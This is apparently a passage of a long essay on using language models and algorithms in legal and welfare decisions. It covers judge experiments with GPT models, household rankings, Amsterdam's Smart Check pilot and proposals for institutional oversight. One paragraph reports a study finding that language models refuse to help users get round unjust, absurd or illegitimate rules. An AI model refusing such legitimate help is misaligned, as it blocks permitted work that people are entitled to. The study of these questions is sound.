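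## The case for letting language models and other systems weigh the particulars

Asking every applicant an open question is easy, but at ten minutes a letter, staff at an agency with 100,000 applicants would need almost 17,000 hours to read the answers. A language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, can process the same letters quickly and cheaply. It can also process the caseworker's notes and the statute, and write reasons for a decision.

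Earlier scores could do none of this, and Binns's argument that only humans can do individual justice depended on that limit. A model that reads letters turns some unrecorded facts (U) into recorded ones (X). The housing applicant can write that her violent relative is in prison but his brothers still have keys, even if nobody at the housing office had thought to ask about brothers.

Some facts will still be missing, because people leave out things they are ashamed of or don't realise matter. A model also has to give the facts it reads the right weight. Researchers have begun to test this by giving models the same cases as judges and caseworkers.

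### GPT-4o as an appeal judge

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 American federal judges and later with 91 students. Participants decided an appeal by a military leader convicted of helping others commit war crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Some participants received a precedent that required this proof, and others received one that did not, which supported the conviction. Depending on the version, the defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war or publicly ridiculed the tribunal. This later conduct was meant to have no bearing on the legal question.

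In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026, the journal version), OpenAI's GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and the students did so about 91% of the time, but the judges did so only 40% of the time. Across all versions of the case, the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant than that of the sympathetic one. The difference for GPT-4o was small and not statistically significant.

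Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it follows the law and disregards everything else. That label slightly overstates how closely it follows the law. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported it, but also in about three-quarters of the runs when the precedent supported overturning it. It may have learned from its training text that most appeals fail.

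Instructions did little to change this. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, its opinions mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work and then dismissed it. Sympathy had a measurable effect with only one prompt, which asked the model to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. By their description, the model then endorsed the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often.

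For the journal version, Posner and Saran also ran newer models, most of them at two settings for output randomness. In 12 of 14 repetitions, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Of the eight repetitions with models that could take the full documents, three favoured the sympathetic defendant (both runs of Llama 4 Scout and one of GPT-4.1), one run of Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic one, and the other four, including both runs of Gemini 3 Pro, showed no effect. They suggest that GPT-4o missed the subtle cues because it worked from summaries. That seems unlikely, since the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

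They conclude that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, because it decided like students and nobody would want students on the bench. This doesn't follow, since students may lack judgement in general and still be right to ignore a man's later charm when the question is what the prosecution had to prove. For the same reason, the experiment is a poor test of equity. Aristotle's equitable judge departs from a rule where it fails its own purpose, and nothing about this defendant suggested that the rule had failed. The experiment does show that a model can repeat a detail of a case accurately and give it no weight, even when instructed to weigh it.

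### GPT-5 and the car accident

A more ordinary case gives judges a better reason to depart from the rule. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann in which 61 federal judges considered the case of a passenger badly hurt in a car accident. Her pain, disfigurement and other non-economic losses came to $750,000. Kansas law, as the materials presented it, capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. Half the versions were set in a Wyoming court, which had to use the law of the state where the accident happened. The rest were set in South Dakota, which has a looser standard and uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

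The judges reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs during 2025. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 significantly favoured the more sympathetic party. But the judges seemed to dislike the cap, which they applied in 31% of cases when the law required it in 46%. The gap was wider under South Dakota's standard than under Wyoming's rule, as one would expect if judges used the discretion the standard gave them to compensate the woman fully.

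Whether these were errors is debatable. As Posner and Saran point out, the South Dakota standard lists several factors and permits a judge to depart from the law of the parties' home state. One judge chose Kansas because the car rental, the accident and the hospital treatment were all there. If that was a legitimate use of the standard, some of the 48% were not mistakes. But a legislature that caps damages intends some badly injured people to receive less than their full loss. A judge who avoids the cap out of pity is overruling the lawmakers rather than deciding as they would have if present.

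The other models varied widely:

| Model | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4o and the two Llama models avoided the cap somewhat as the judges did, but the strongest models did not. This evidence suggests that newer systems are getting better at applying rules, but it doesn't show that they are getting better at identifying when a rule gives a bad result.

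*Blind Refusal* (2026) comes closer to testing equity. Its test cases include some in which a rule is valid and properly applied, but the person's circumstances justify breaking it this once. Overall, it finds that language models refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules. A model that won't help a citizen get round a rule might still grant an exception if an agency authorised it to, but the reluctance would be a bad sign in an adjudicator.

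Models can also mishandle exceptions that are written into the law. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports failures by leading models on eligibility rules with chains of exceptions, such as a benefit that excludes students, except those with children, unless their partner has an income. It proposes that a model translate the rules into a formal language once, and that a conventional program then apply them. Each route to eligibility becomes a separate branch, so failing one cannot cancel another, and the same facts always give the same answer. The program would apply the written exceptions for students reliably, but it would again depend on a fixed list of facts and could not find an unwritten exception.

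### Ranking homeless households

Unlike the two court cases, much frontline work has no legal answer to check against, because officials have to decide who most needs a scarce place. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested two small open models, Llama-3-8B and a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on the intake questionnaires of 1,584 households in St. Louis. Each model was repeatedly asked to pick the more vulnerable of two households, and a standard method combined its choices into a ranking. The study ran the whole procedure twice for each model.

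The researchers compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 between two runs of the same model, and from about −0.20 to 0.22 between the models' rankings and the city's main vulnerability score. Some of the disagreement between runs may have come from comparing only about 40% of the possible pairs. The models were also weak even for 2025, because the researchers kept the confidential files on their own computers and could not use the large commercial systems.

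A separate test, on ten published pairs of household profiles, could include larger models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight models tended to assign the better housing to the household with the lower risk, while GPT-3.5 nearly always assigned it to the one with the higher risk. American homelessness services are supposed to put the most vulnerable first. The prompt didn't state a policy, so an agency could do better by stating one. Otherwise, its choice of software supplier would determine its priorities, probably without the agency realising.

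A model's choices may not even fit together. Suppose it puts household A before B, B before C, and C before A. Any ranking of the three must then contradict one of its judgements. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure this with a coefficient from the 1940s:

ζ = 1 − (circular triples found ÷ largest possible number)

With five households there can be at most five circular triples, so a model that produces two has a ζ of 0.6. The study also measured how far rankings changed from one run to the next. On homelessness and emergency-department cases, Llama was always the most consistent within a run and Qwen the most stable between runs, with DeepSeek often in the middle on both. An agency therefore has to check both kinds of consistency, though neither check would detect a model whose bias was perfectly consistent.

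### AllotNet

A language model's priorities are hard to inspect, so another approach is to build a much smaller model whose weights people can read. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes one for humanitarian aid. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025, and Nowak argues that software will increasingly decide who gets help first, so it should reflect the moral judgement of many cultures rather than its programmer's.

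AllotNet is designed to learn from Allot, an online study in six languages whose participants divide a budget that is always too small. Each option gets a score on seven ethical criteria, which remain secret until 2030 so that they don't influence participants. The model contains eight sets of weights, each representing a different moral outlook, and it estimates from a participant's background how much each outlook applies. The value of an option a to that participant is:

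u(a) = Σ gₖ × (xₐ · Bₖ) + a small correction

Here xₐ is the list of the option's features, Bₖ is the set of weights for outlook k, and gₖ is that outlook's share. The probability of choosing an option is its exp(u) divided by the sum of exp(u) over all options.

Consider an invented example with two outlooks and no correction. Under the first outlook, helping household A is worth 2 and helping household B is worth 1. Under the second, they are worth 1 and 3. For a participant who is 80% the first outlook, A is worth 1.8 and B 1.4, so the model predicts a 60% chance of choosing A. For a participant who is 80% the second, A is worth 1.2 and B 2.6, and the chance falls to about 20%. Keeping the outlooks separate matters because a single average could produce a rule that no group of participants holds.

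The correct moral weights of real people are unknown, so Nowak tested the model on a synthetic population. The program generated 104 million responses from moral types that were fixed in advance and hidden from the model. The model then had to recover those types, and it passed all 16 checks. This shows that the method can find the kind of moral pattern its designer planted, but not that real people's judgements have such a pattern. When Nowak published, AllotNet had learned nothing from real data, and the study's only users had been 12 testers.

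For actual households, AllotNet reads a standard intake form and draws up a queue. A human can change the weights, veto a choice and ask which criteria led to it. The system may not reject anyone on its own, but households still waiting when the money runs out get nothing. Nowak warns against "cold cost-effectiveness", but the queue still ranks aid packages by how much weighted need each dollar relieves, so a desperate household that is expensive to help can fall behind a less needy one.

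AllotNet's intake form has no place to record the brothers with the keys. A language model can take them into account, but nobody can look up what weight it gives them, whereas AllotNet's main weights fit in a table of 120 numbers that anyone can dispute.

### Drafts that a human signs

Language models are already used in private arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute pay someone other than a court to decide it. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes it as the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards, as arbitrators' decisions are called. The association trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, and its use is voluntary.

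According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties check the software's summaries of their submissions, then review its analysis of the case. A human arbitrator evaluates the result and issues the award. The association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the software had not yet produced an award. It was due to expand to other kinds of dispute later that year.

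Letting the parties correct the summary protects them, and a benefits office could copy this cheaply. Deanna Amato could have pointed out the missing fortnights. Other features would be harder to transfer because benefit claimants, unlike construction firms, usually have no lawyer and can't decline the service.

Judges are using the technology less formally. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, mentions surveys in which most federal judges reported some use of AI. One appeal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed it, though others may not disclose their use. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award for relying too much on AI,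 and raises the problem of detecting such overreliance when the text contains no obvious mistakes such as invented citations.

### Errors, reasons and responsibility

Supporters of these systems can fairly argue that using the same model for everyone would make an applicant's chances depend less on whether a caseworker was tired. But a model can also repeat the same mistake for everyone. In the car accident case, GPT-4.1 was right 50% of the time and the judges 52%. The judges' wrong answers were spread across most versions of the case, while GPT-4.1 was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. It apparently applied the law of the parties' home state whatever the court's rule was. A Wyoming litigant who lost before one judge might win before another, but running GPT-4.1 again would not have helped. An error this regular is easier to find and fix if someone tests the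 model on cases with known answers before using it, but there may be no known answers for decisions such as who most needs a flat.

The reasons a model gives are weaker evidence of how it reached its decision than they appear to be. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the war crimes appeal as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should consider consequences, its reasons changed to include the realities of modern warfare, but it upheld the conviction as before. Human judges' reasons are no better as evidence, since sympathy influenced the judges' decisions and none of them mentioned it.

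A model's decisions are easier to test than a judge's, an advantage that critics tend to overlook. Overnight, an agency can have a model decide a case 25 times with the defendant's remorse in the file and 25 times without it, which nobody could ask of a judge. An applicant who suspects that her postcode or her accent in a transcript counted against her could ask for the same test. The test is imperfect because removing one fact can change what the model infers about others. For example, if the file no longer mentions a child, the model may also treat the applicant as younger. Still, repeated runs reveal more about what influenced the decision than a paragraph of reasons does.

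No such test makes the model answerable for its decisions. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's point that a machine can never stand trial applies however well the model reads a case. Posner and Saran add a political version of this point, doubting that voters would accept judgement by a machine they cannot influence through appointments. In the lecture, Posner said that in very close cases he wanted "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". This makes more sense as a claim about who answers for the choice than as a defence of human judgement, since a coin has no insight into the case.

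A person who signs a decision drafted by a model can be blamed for it, but may have had little influence on the result. In a benefits office, other people would already have chosen the model, written its instructions and decided whether to test it, and those choices would affect every applicant.

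## The case for moving control from the reviewer to the institution

Some researchers think governments rely far too much on the person who signs off on each decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that agencies should justify an algorithm and win public approval for it before it affects anyone's case. He calls this institutional oversight.

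Green read 41 policy documents, more than half of them laws or bills, that describe how humans should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does in Europe. An agency can avoid such a rule by having someone click "approve", and the rule doesn't cover the many high-stakes systems in which a person already makes the final decision. Fourteen documents emphasise officials' discretion. Ten of these concern risk tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. The makers and users of these tools respond to worries about errors by pointing out that staff are allowed to override the score. The other seven documents call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

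These policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green says most research finds that they can't do so reliably. Part of his explanation is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Green also doubts that reviewers can do the narrower task of noticing the occasional decisive fact that the algorithm leaves out, because people who see a score tend to give more weight to whatever it measures.

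### False comfort and misplaced blame

Green also argues that requiring human oversight does harm, because it makes bad tools acceptable. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court worried about the errors and biases of risk scores but allowed them because judges could use their discretion. It then upheld the sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any.

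The requirement for human review also shifts blame onto the people who use a system. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies that made the software and the police chief both blamed the officers who used it. The chief said on television that the investigation had failed, not the software, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but they hadn't chosen to give the police such an inaccurate tool.

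An agency can benefit from this arrangement whatever happens. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people objected.

### Justification and approval before use

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must first write a report showing that the use doesn't cross a "red line", which marks uses a society should prohibit however well the tool works. The agency must then assess in the report how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed tests of accuracy and fairness for this particular task, predicts something the agency can measure reasonably well, and has code and training data that outsiders can inspect. The tests should be more demanding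 when the stakes are higher.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Humans decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | Humans decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people and an algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, then testing the officials who would use the tool and monitoring them after launch. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test before deployment.

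The public, or a body accountable to it, then decides whether to approve the report. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting and votes on it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final version responds to them. This is a weaker check than the Cambridge vote because the agency still makes the final decision.

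Green protects the individual case mainly by keeping algorithms out of decisions that depend on it. He would allow them for pure prediction problems but not for decisions that balance a prediction against other considerations. It can be hard to tell which kind a decision is, as with bail. Green says judges must balance many factors when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, while Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study New York partly because the law there told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. Whether the sole carer has a chance to have her situation considered could therefore depend on how officials classified bail decisions years before her arrest.

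### Tests and records

In an earlier proposal, *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron starts from two protections in American law. People should get notice and a hearing when an agency decides their case, and the public should get a say when it makes a general rule. Automated systems make rules and decide cases at the same time, because the programmer's version of the rule decides every case, yet they often provide neither protection. Colorado's benefits software, for example, asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars. Because of a programming error, it also applied unlawful income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid.

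Citron would require the software to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step, including who entered the facts. Hearing officers would be trained to recognise automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and would have to explain in writing any reliance on the computer's findings. Agencies would publish the code and test it on hypothetical cases written by independent experts, before launch and whenever the policy changed. A test case about someone who worked for only half the year would have quickly exposed the error in Robodebt. But testing is of little use if an agency doesn't want to know the result, and the department's own lawyers had already warned that averaging income might be unlawful.

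She also wanted courts to change how they weigh the cost of a fair hearing. Suppose a claimant loses $5,000 in benefits and needs a $40,000 expert to find the fault in the software. A court that compares only those two figures will refuse to pay for the expert. But if the same fault has cost 1,000 other people $5,000 each, finding it is worth another $5 million. If courts counted those losses, they could justify the expense of using one unusual case to correct the rule.

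Citron opposed automating policies that let people plead extenuating circumstances, because software can't anticipate those circumstances. She warned that agencies might abandon such policies because they are hard to automate. The Dutch cabinet refused a hardship clause in 2004 for a similar reason.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) borrows from English administrative law, under which courts generally ask whether an authority followed a proper process, not whether its decision was right. The authority must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and it can't hand the decision entirely to someone else. A court can often check this without understanding the model, by looking at which factors the designers chose, what data went in and how officials used the output.

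For the institution to take over this control, the agency must keep suitable records of how it commissioned the system, built the model, made decisions with it and later investigated it. Cobbe and colleagues call this reviewability. They prefer it to explaining the model to everyone affected, because explanations leave people to find the faults in systems they had no choice about. They also warn against keeping or disclosing everything, since too many documents can make the important ones hard to find.

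In Deanna Amato's case, good records would have shown that the department had her fortnightly earnings but disregarded them, which a court could have treated as ignoring relevant information. Reviewability helps less when someone is harmed by a cruel rule that officials applied properly. In the Dutch childcare cases, perfect records would only have confirmed that officials followed the all-or-nothing rule.

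### Contesting a decision

Records help the person affected only if that person can challenge the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse. People who seek recourse accept that the decision was correct and try to change their situation to get a different one next time, while people who contest a decision think it was wrong. For example, if a housing office tells an applicant that she would have qualified with €800 less in savings, she could seek recourse by spending €800, or contest the decision because the money belongs to her mother.

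Human review can make a decision harder to contest. As *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out, when an official has the final say, the applicant needs to understand both how the machine produced its recommendation and how the official used it. The official may blame the score, while the software's supplier says the official was free to ignore it.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that research and regulation concentrate on telling people why a decision was made and neglect other obstacles to challenging it. A person may be unable to verify the explanation, or may have evidence but nowhere to present it. Eric Loomis, for instance, could go to court but couldn't examine the scoring method. People also need clear standards to argue from and a remedy if they win.

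*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests that agencies give people notice in plain language, a simple way to file a challenge and an impartial second look by a fixed deadline, and that they be required to respond to substantial points. It also proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed. Agencies may resist. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists ways institutions respond to challenges, including denying responsibility, playing down the harm, closing off routes of complaint and delaying. In Arkansas, legal aid groups and beneficiaries had to sue over a scoring tool that sharply cut the hours of home care people received.

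Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that work on human oversight usually centres on whether the professional who operates the system, such as a judge or caseworker, still exercises sound judgement. Such work gives less attention to whether the person being judged can "understand, question, and reshape" the decision. Ji is mainly concerned with choices that shape a whole life, such as a career. Suppose an employment office's software steers an unemployed cook towards warehouse work because it predicts she would find such a job fastest. Recourse might show her how to qualify for a different course, but it would not help her ask whether the fastest job is the right aim or work out what she wants instead.

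That seems a fair criticism of many services that claim to offer people a choice. It applies less well to someone who just wants the correct payment by Friday. Asking claimants to reshape the system that pays them could also burden them in the way Cobbe and colleagues warn against. Ombudsmen, advocacy groups and claimants' councils can do some of this work on claimants' behalf, if these bodies can find out how the system operates.

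### What an algorithm register left out

Several Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined one city's register entry for Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. Eight people took part in the study: four municipal staff who managed Avola or the city's algorithm policy, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office, and two staff of civil society groups. None were caseworkers or claimants.

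Participants drew the people, documents and institutions around Avola, and the researchers then used a method from industrial safety engineering to trace how a harmful error could get past each safeguard. They begin with an out-of-date record, which leads Avola to advise wrongly that a claimant is ineligible. The caseworker accepts this because the program seems simply to apply the law. A civil society participant pointed out that the register can't show caseworkers' working conditions, such as time pressure or having to justify to quality-control staff any departure from the program's advice.

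A claimant's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city doesn't track Avola's error rates, so nobody may notice that other people have had the same problem. According to the city's human rights assessment, errors happen but are too marginal to put a figure on. If the claimant turns to the ombudsman, the ombudsman will find that the assessment mentions "legal tests" of the software but doesn't describe them. A group that wanted to sue would struggle to find evidence, because the public register states that the city carried out the assessments but not what they found.

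The researchers identified these failures as possible but did not observe them, and they found no evidence in the assessment that Avola violated anyone's rights. But the exercise shows that a system can have a caseworker, a complaints procedure, an ombudsman and a court, and still not give any of them the information needed to correct a mistake. The city could easily count the errors. The ombudsman's staff had a separate concern, that a map of systems shows little about the person. One of them noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

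### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam's system failed even though the city followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to replace caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings are fairly easy to follow.

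Journalists at Lighthouse Reports analysed the results of each stage. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. But its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants (39.6%) than for others (33.3%). The city chose to reduce the first gap, to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. Its data scientists changed the weight of past cases according to the applicant's nationality, which removed most of that gap.

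In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. That November, the official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

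Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the city's Personal Data Commission had all approved the project. The main opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Its criticism led the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the Participation Council asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city carried on. The elected city council learned of the pilot in the month it was due to start, and one member complained that the city was informing councillors without asking them to vote.

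The IEAI (2025), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, concluded from a separate participation project in Amsterdam that organisers must define clear objectives so that participants know what to expect. The Participation Council could influence the model's variables but could not refuse the model, which it most wanted to do.

Smart Check supports Green's view that control should not depend on reviewers. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes three human steps after a flag: one employee checked whether an investigation was justified, another investigated, and a third decided on the application. But an employee reading one file could not see that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The city found this by comparing results across the whole pilot.

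The case offers less support for approval in advance. In internal tests before the pilot, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and its bias by nationality seemed to have gone. A city council could reasonably have approved it on that evidence. Approval would therefore be safer if it expired after a few months unless results from real cases confirmed the tests. The public would also need to see those results. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than the caseworkers.

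Other Dutch cities have withdrawn systems. Rotterdam suspended its fraud model after an investigation by Lighthouse Reports found bias against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The city told the journalists that it had never run code to test for such bias.

### Refusing to build the system

Some critics think Amsterdam should never have started the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, questioned whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Amnesty International and some welfare recipients argue that the public sector should not use AI for such decisions at all.

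The British academic Dan McQuillan has developed this view most fully. In 2018 he proposed people's councils through which affected communities could challenge machine learning systems, and in *Resisting AI* (2022) he argued that AI tends to intensify the harm that institutions already do to marginalised people. Calo and Citron also go beyond procedural repairs in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). They point out that agencies hold so much power because they are supposed to respond expertly and flexibly to changing conditions, so an agency that automates this work away weakens the case for its power.

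A reviewer who checks whether a flag is correct takes the purpose of flagging people for granted. If that purpose is wrong, correct flags do harm too. This is why Green would ban police facial recognition and predictive policing. Greater accuracy would make the surveillance more effective, and better human oversight would make it harder to argue that the police shouldn't have these tools.

But refusing a tool doesn't end the practice it was used for. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that returning to a biased process is also a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, replied that the council had always called the old process discriminatory. To be consistent, she and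 her colleagues would have to oppose much of the investigating as well as the software. The city could change only part of that because, it says, national law obliges municipalities to punish mistakes.

Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks it is almost impossible to rule out discrimination in algorithms, partly because you can only really establish it after it has happened. Even so, she finds it hard to say whether governments should stop using them to detect fraud. The case for refusing to use an algorithm is most convincing where even a correct result would be unjust, as with a system for tracking peaceful protesters. Few people object to finding real fraud, so in welfare the case for refusal depends more on how many innocent people an agency has to investigate and how harshly it treats honest mistakes.

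### Delay, majorities and people who never appeal

Public approval takes time, and delay harms people if the new tool is better than current practice. If an algorithm could cut jailing in New York as far as the bail simulations suggest, every year of hearings would leave thousands of people in jail unnecessarily. Green would by default keep human decision-making until research shows the algorithm helps, yet nobody requires judges to pass a similar test. He does say, though, that rejecting an algorithm needn't mean leaving things as they are.

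In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai would have administrators themselves ask whether a proposed use meets the preconditions for AI and is likely to outperform the status quo. This would be faster, and it would compare the tool with the officials it would assist or replace. But the agency that wants the tool would also be judging its merits, and in Amsterdam the people running the project were the most confident about it. A compromise would be to let an agency begin a small trial quickly but require a public vote before wider use. Suppliers of language models replace them often, and a council can't hold a hearing on every version. Agencies that rely on these models could rerun Citron's test cases after each change and return to the council only if the results differed noticeably.

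A majority may also approve a harsh system. Australia's Cabinet approved the proposal that became Robodebt, although the document left out the averaging. In the Netherlands, the strict childcare rules came partly from parliament's own legislation. Welfare recipients are a minority almost everywhere, and in Amsterdam they numbered about 35,000 at the end of 2024. Green's red lines are supposed to protect people in this position, but the protection is weak if the same legislature sets them and approves the systems. It would be stronger if courts could enforce them. A veto for a body like the Participation Council would also help, but 15 unelected people could then block a policy that voters wanted.

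Few people appeal. Green notes that appeals put the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use them. KFF, a research organisation, studied Medicare Advantage, the American programme through which private insurers provide public health cover, mostly to older people. It found that patients and doctors appealed only about a tenth of the insurers' refusals to authorise treatment in 2022. Insurers fully or partly reversed more than four-fifths of the refusals that were appealed. Out of 1,000 refusals, that means about 100 appeals and a little over 80 successes. Most of the other 900 refusals may have been right, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if only one in ten was wrong, 90 people went without treatment they should have had, more than the appeals helped.

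Institutional oversight can make up for some of this if an agency treats a successful appeal as evidence that other cases decided the same way may also be wrong. The agency would then look for files with the same fault and correct them without waiting for the people affected to complain. Amato's court case led to something like this for Robodebt, but only after the scheme had run for about four years.

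## Does human review change outcomes?

How often officials overrule an algorithm is weak evidence of what human review does for people, although agencies often cite frequent overrides to defend review and critics cite rare ones to attack it.

Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 200 of the claims are fraudulent. A model flags 650 claims, of which 160 are fraudulent and 490 are honest. One official upholds every flag. A second clears half of the flagged honest claims and, by mistake, a tenth of the fraudulent ones. A third clears as many claims as the second but picks them at random.

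| Official | Override rate | Honest people still accused | Frauds still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every flag | 0% | 490 | 160 |
| Clears half the false flags and a tenth of the true ones | 40% | 245 | 144 |
| Clears the same number at random | 40% | 293 | 96 |

The last two officials have the same override rate, but the one who reads the files spares 48 more honest people and catches 48 more frauds. None of the three finds the 40 fraudulent claims that the model missed, because they see only flagged claims.

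Agreement is just as ambiguous, because an official who agrees with the score in nine cases out of ten may be following it or may have reached the same view alone. To find out how much the score influences decisions, researchers compare officials who see it with similar officials who don't. Measuring the effect of human review would require a different comparison, with decisions based on the score alone. Governments rarely allow such decisions when the stakes are high, so researchers have to work out from records what they would have been. Even when review changes a decision, it may not change what happens to the person. If a judge sets cash bail instead of releasing a defendant without it, a defendant who can pay still goes free.

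### A bail judge in Wisconsin

The best evidence from the courts comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a first hearing either releases a defendant on a signature, with no money to deposit, or sets cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment gives separate scores for missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula then combines these with the county's resources and its tolerance of risk to recommend one of the two outcomes. In a randomised trial, chance decided in which cases the judge saw the recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. Their counts show how little the recommendation moved the judge:

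| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, when the recommendation was cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail, when the recommendation was release | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

In these data, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by between five and six percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, which suggests a larger influence, but the judge agreed with it that often without seeing it. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail hardly changed, because the recommendation led to bail in some cases and release in others.

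The researchers counted two kinds of error: setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on release, and releasing someone who would not. Nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved, but the random assignment still allows the number of errors to be compared. Suppose defendants are randomly divided into two similar groups of 1,000, each with 800 people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases 600 of those 800 in the first group and 620 in the second, needless cash bail falls from 200 people to 180. The fall would still be 20 if the true number were not 800, because it would be the same in both groups.

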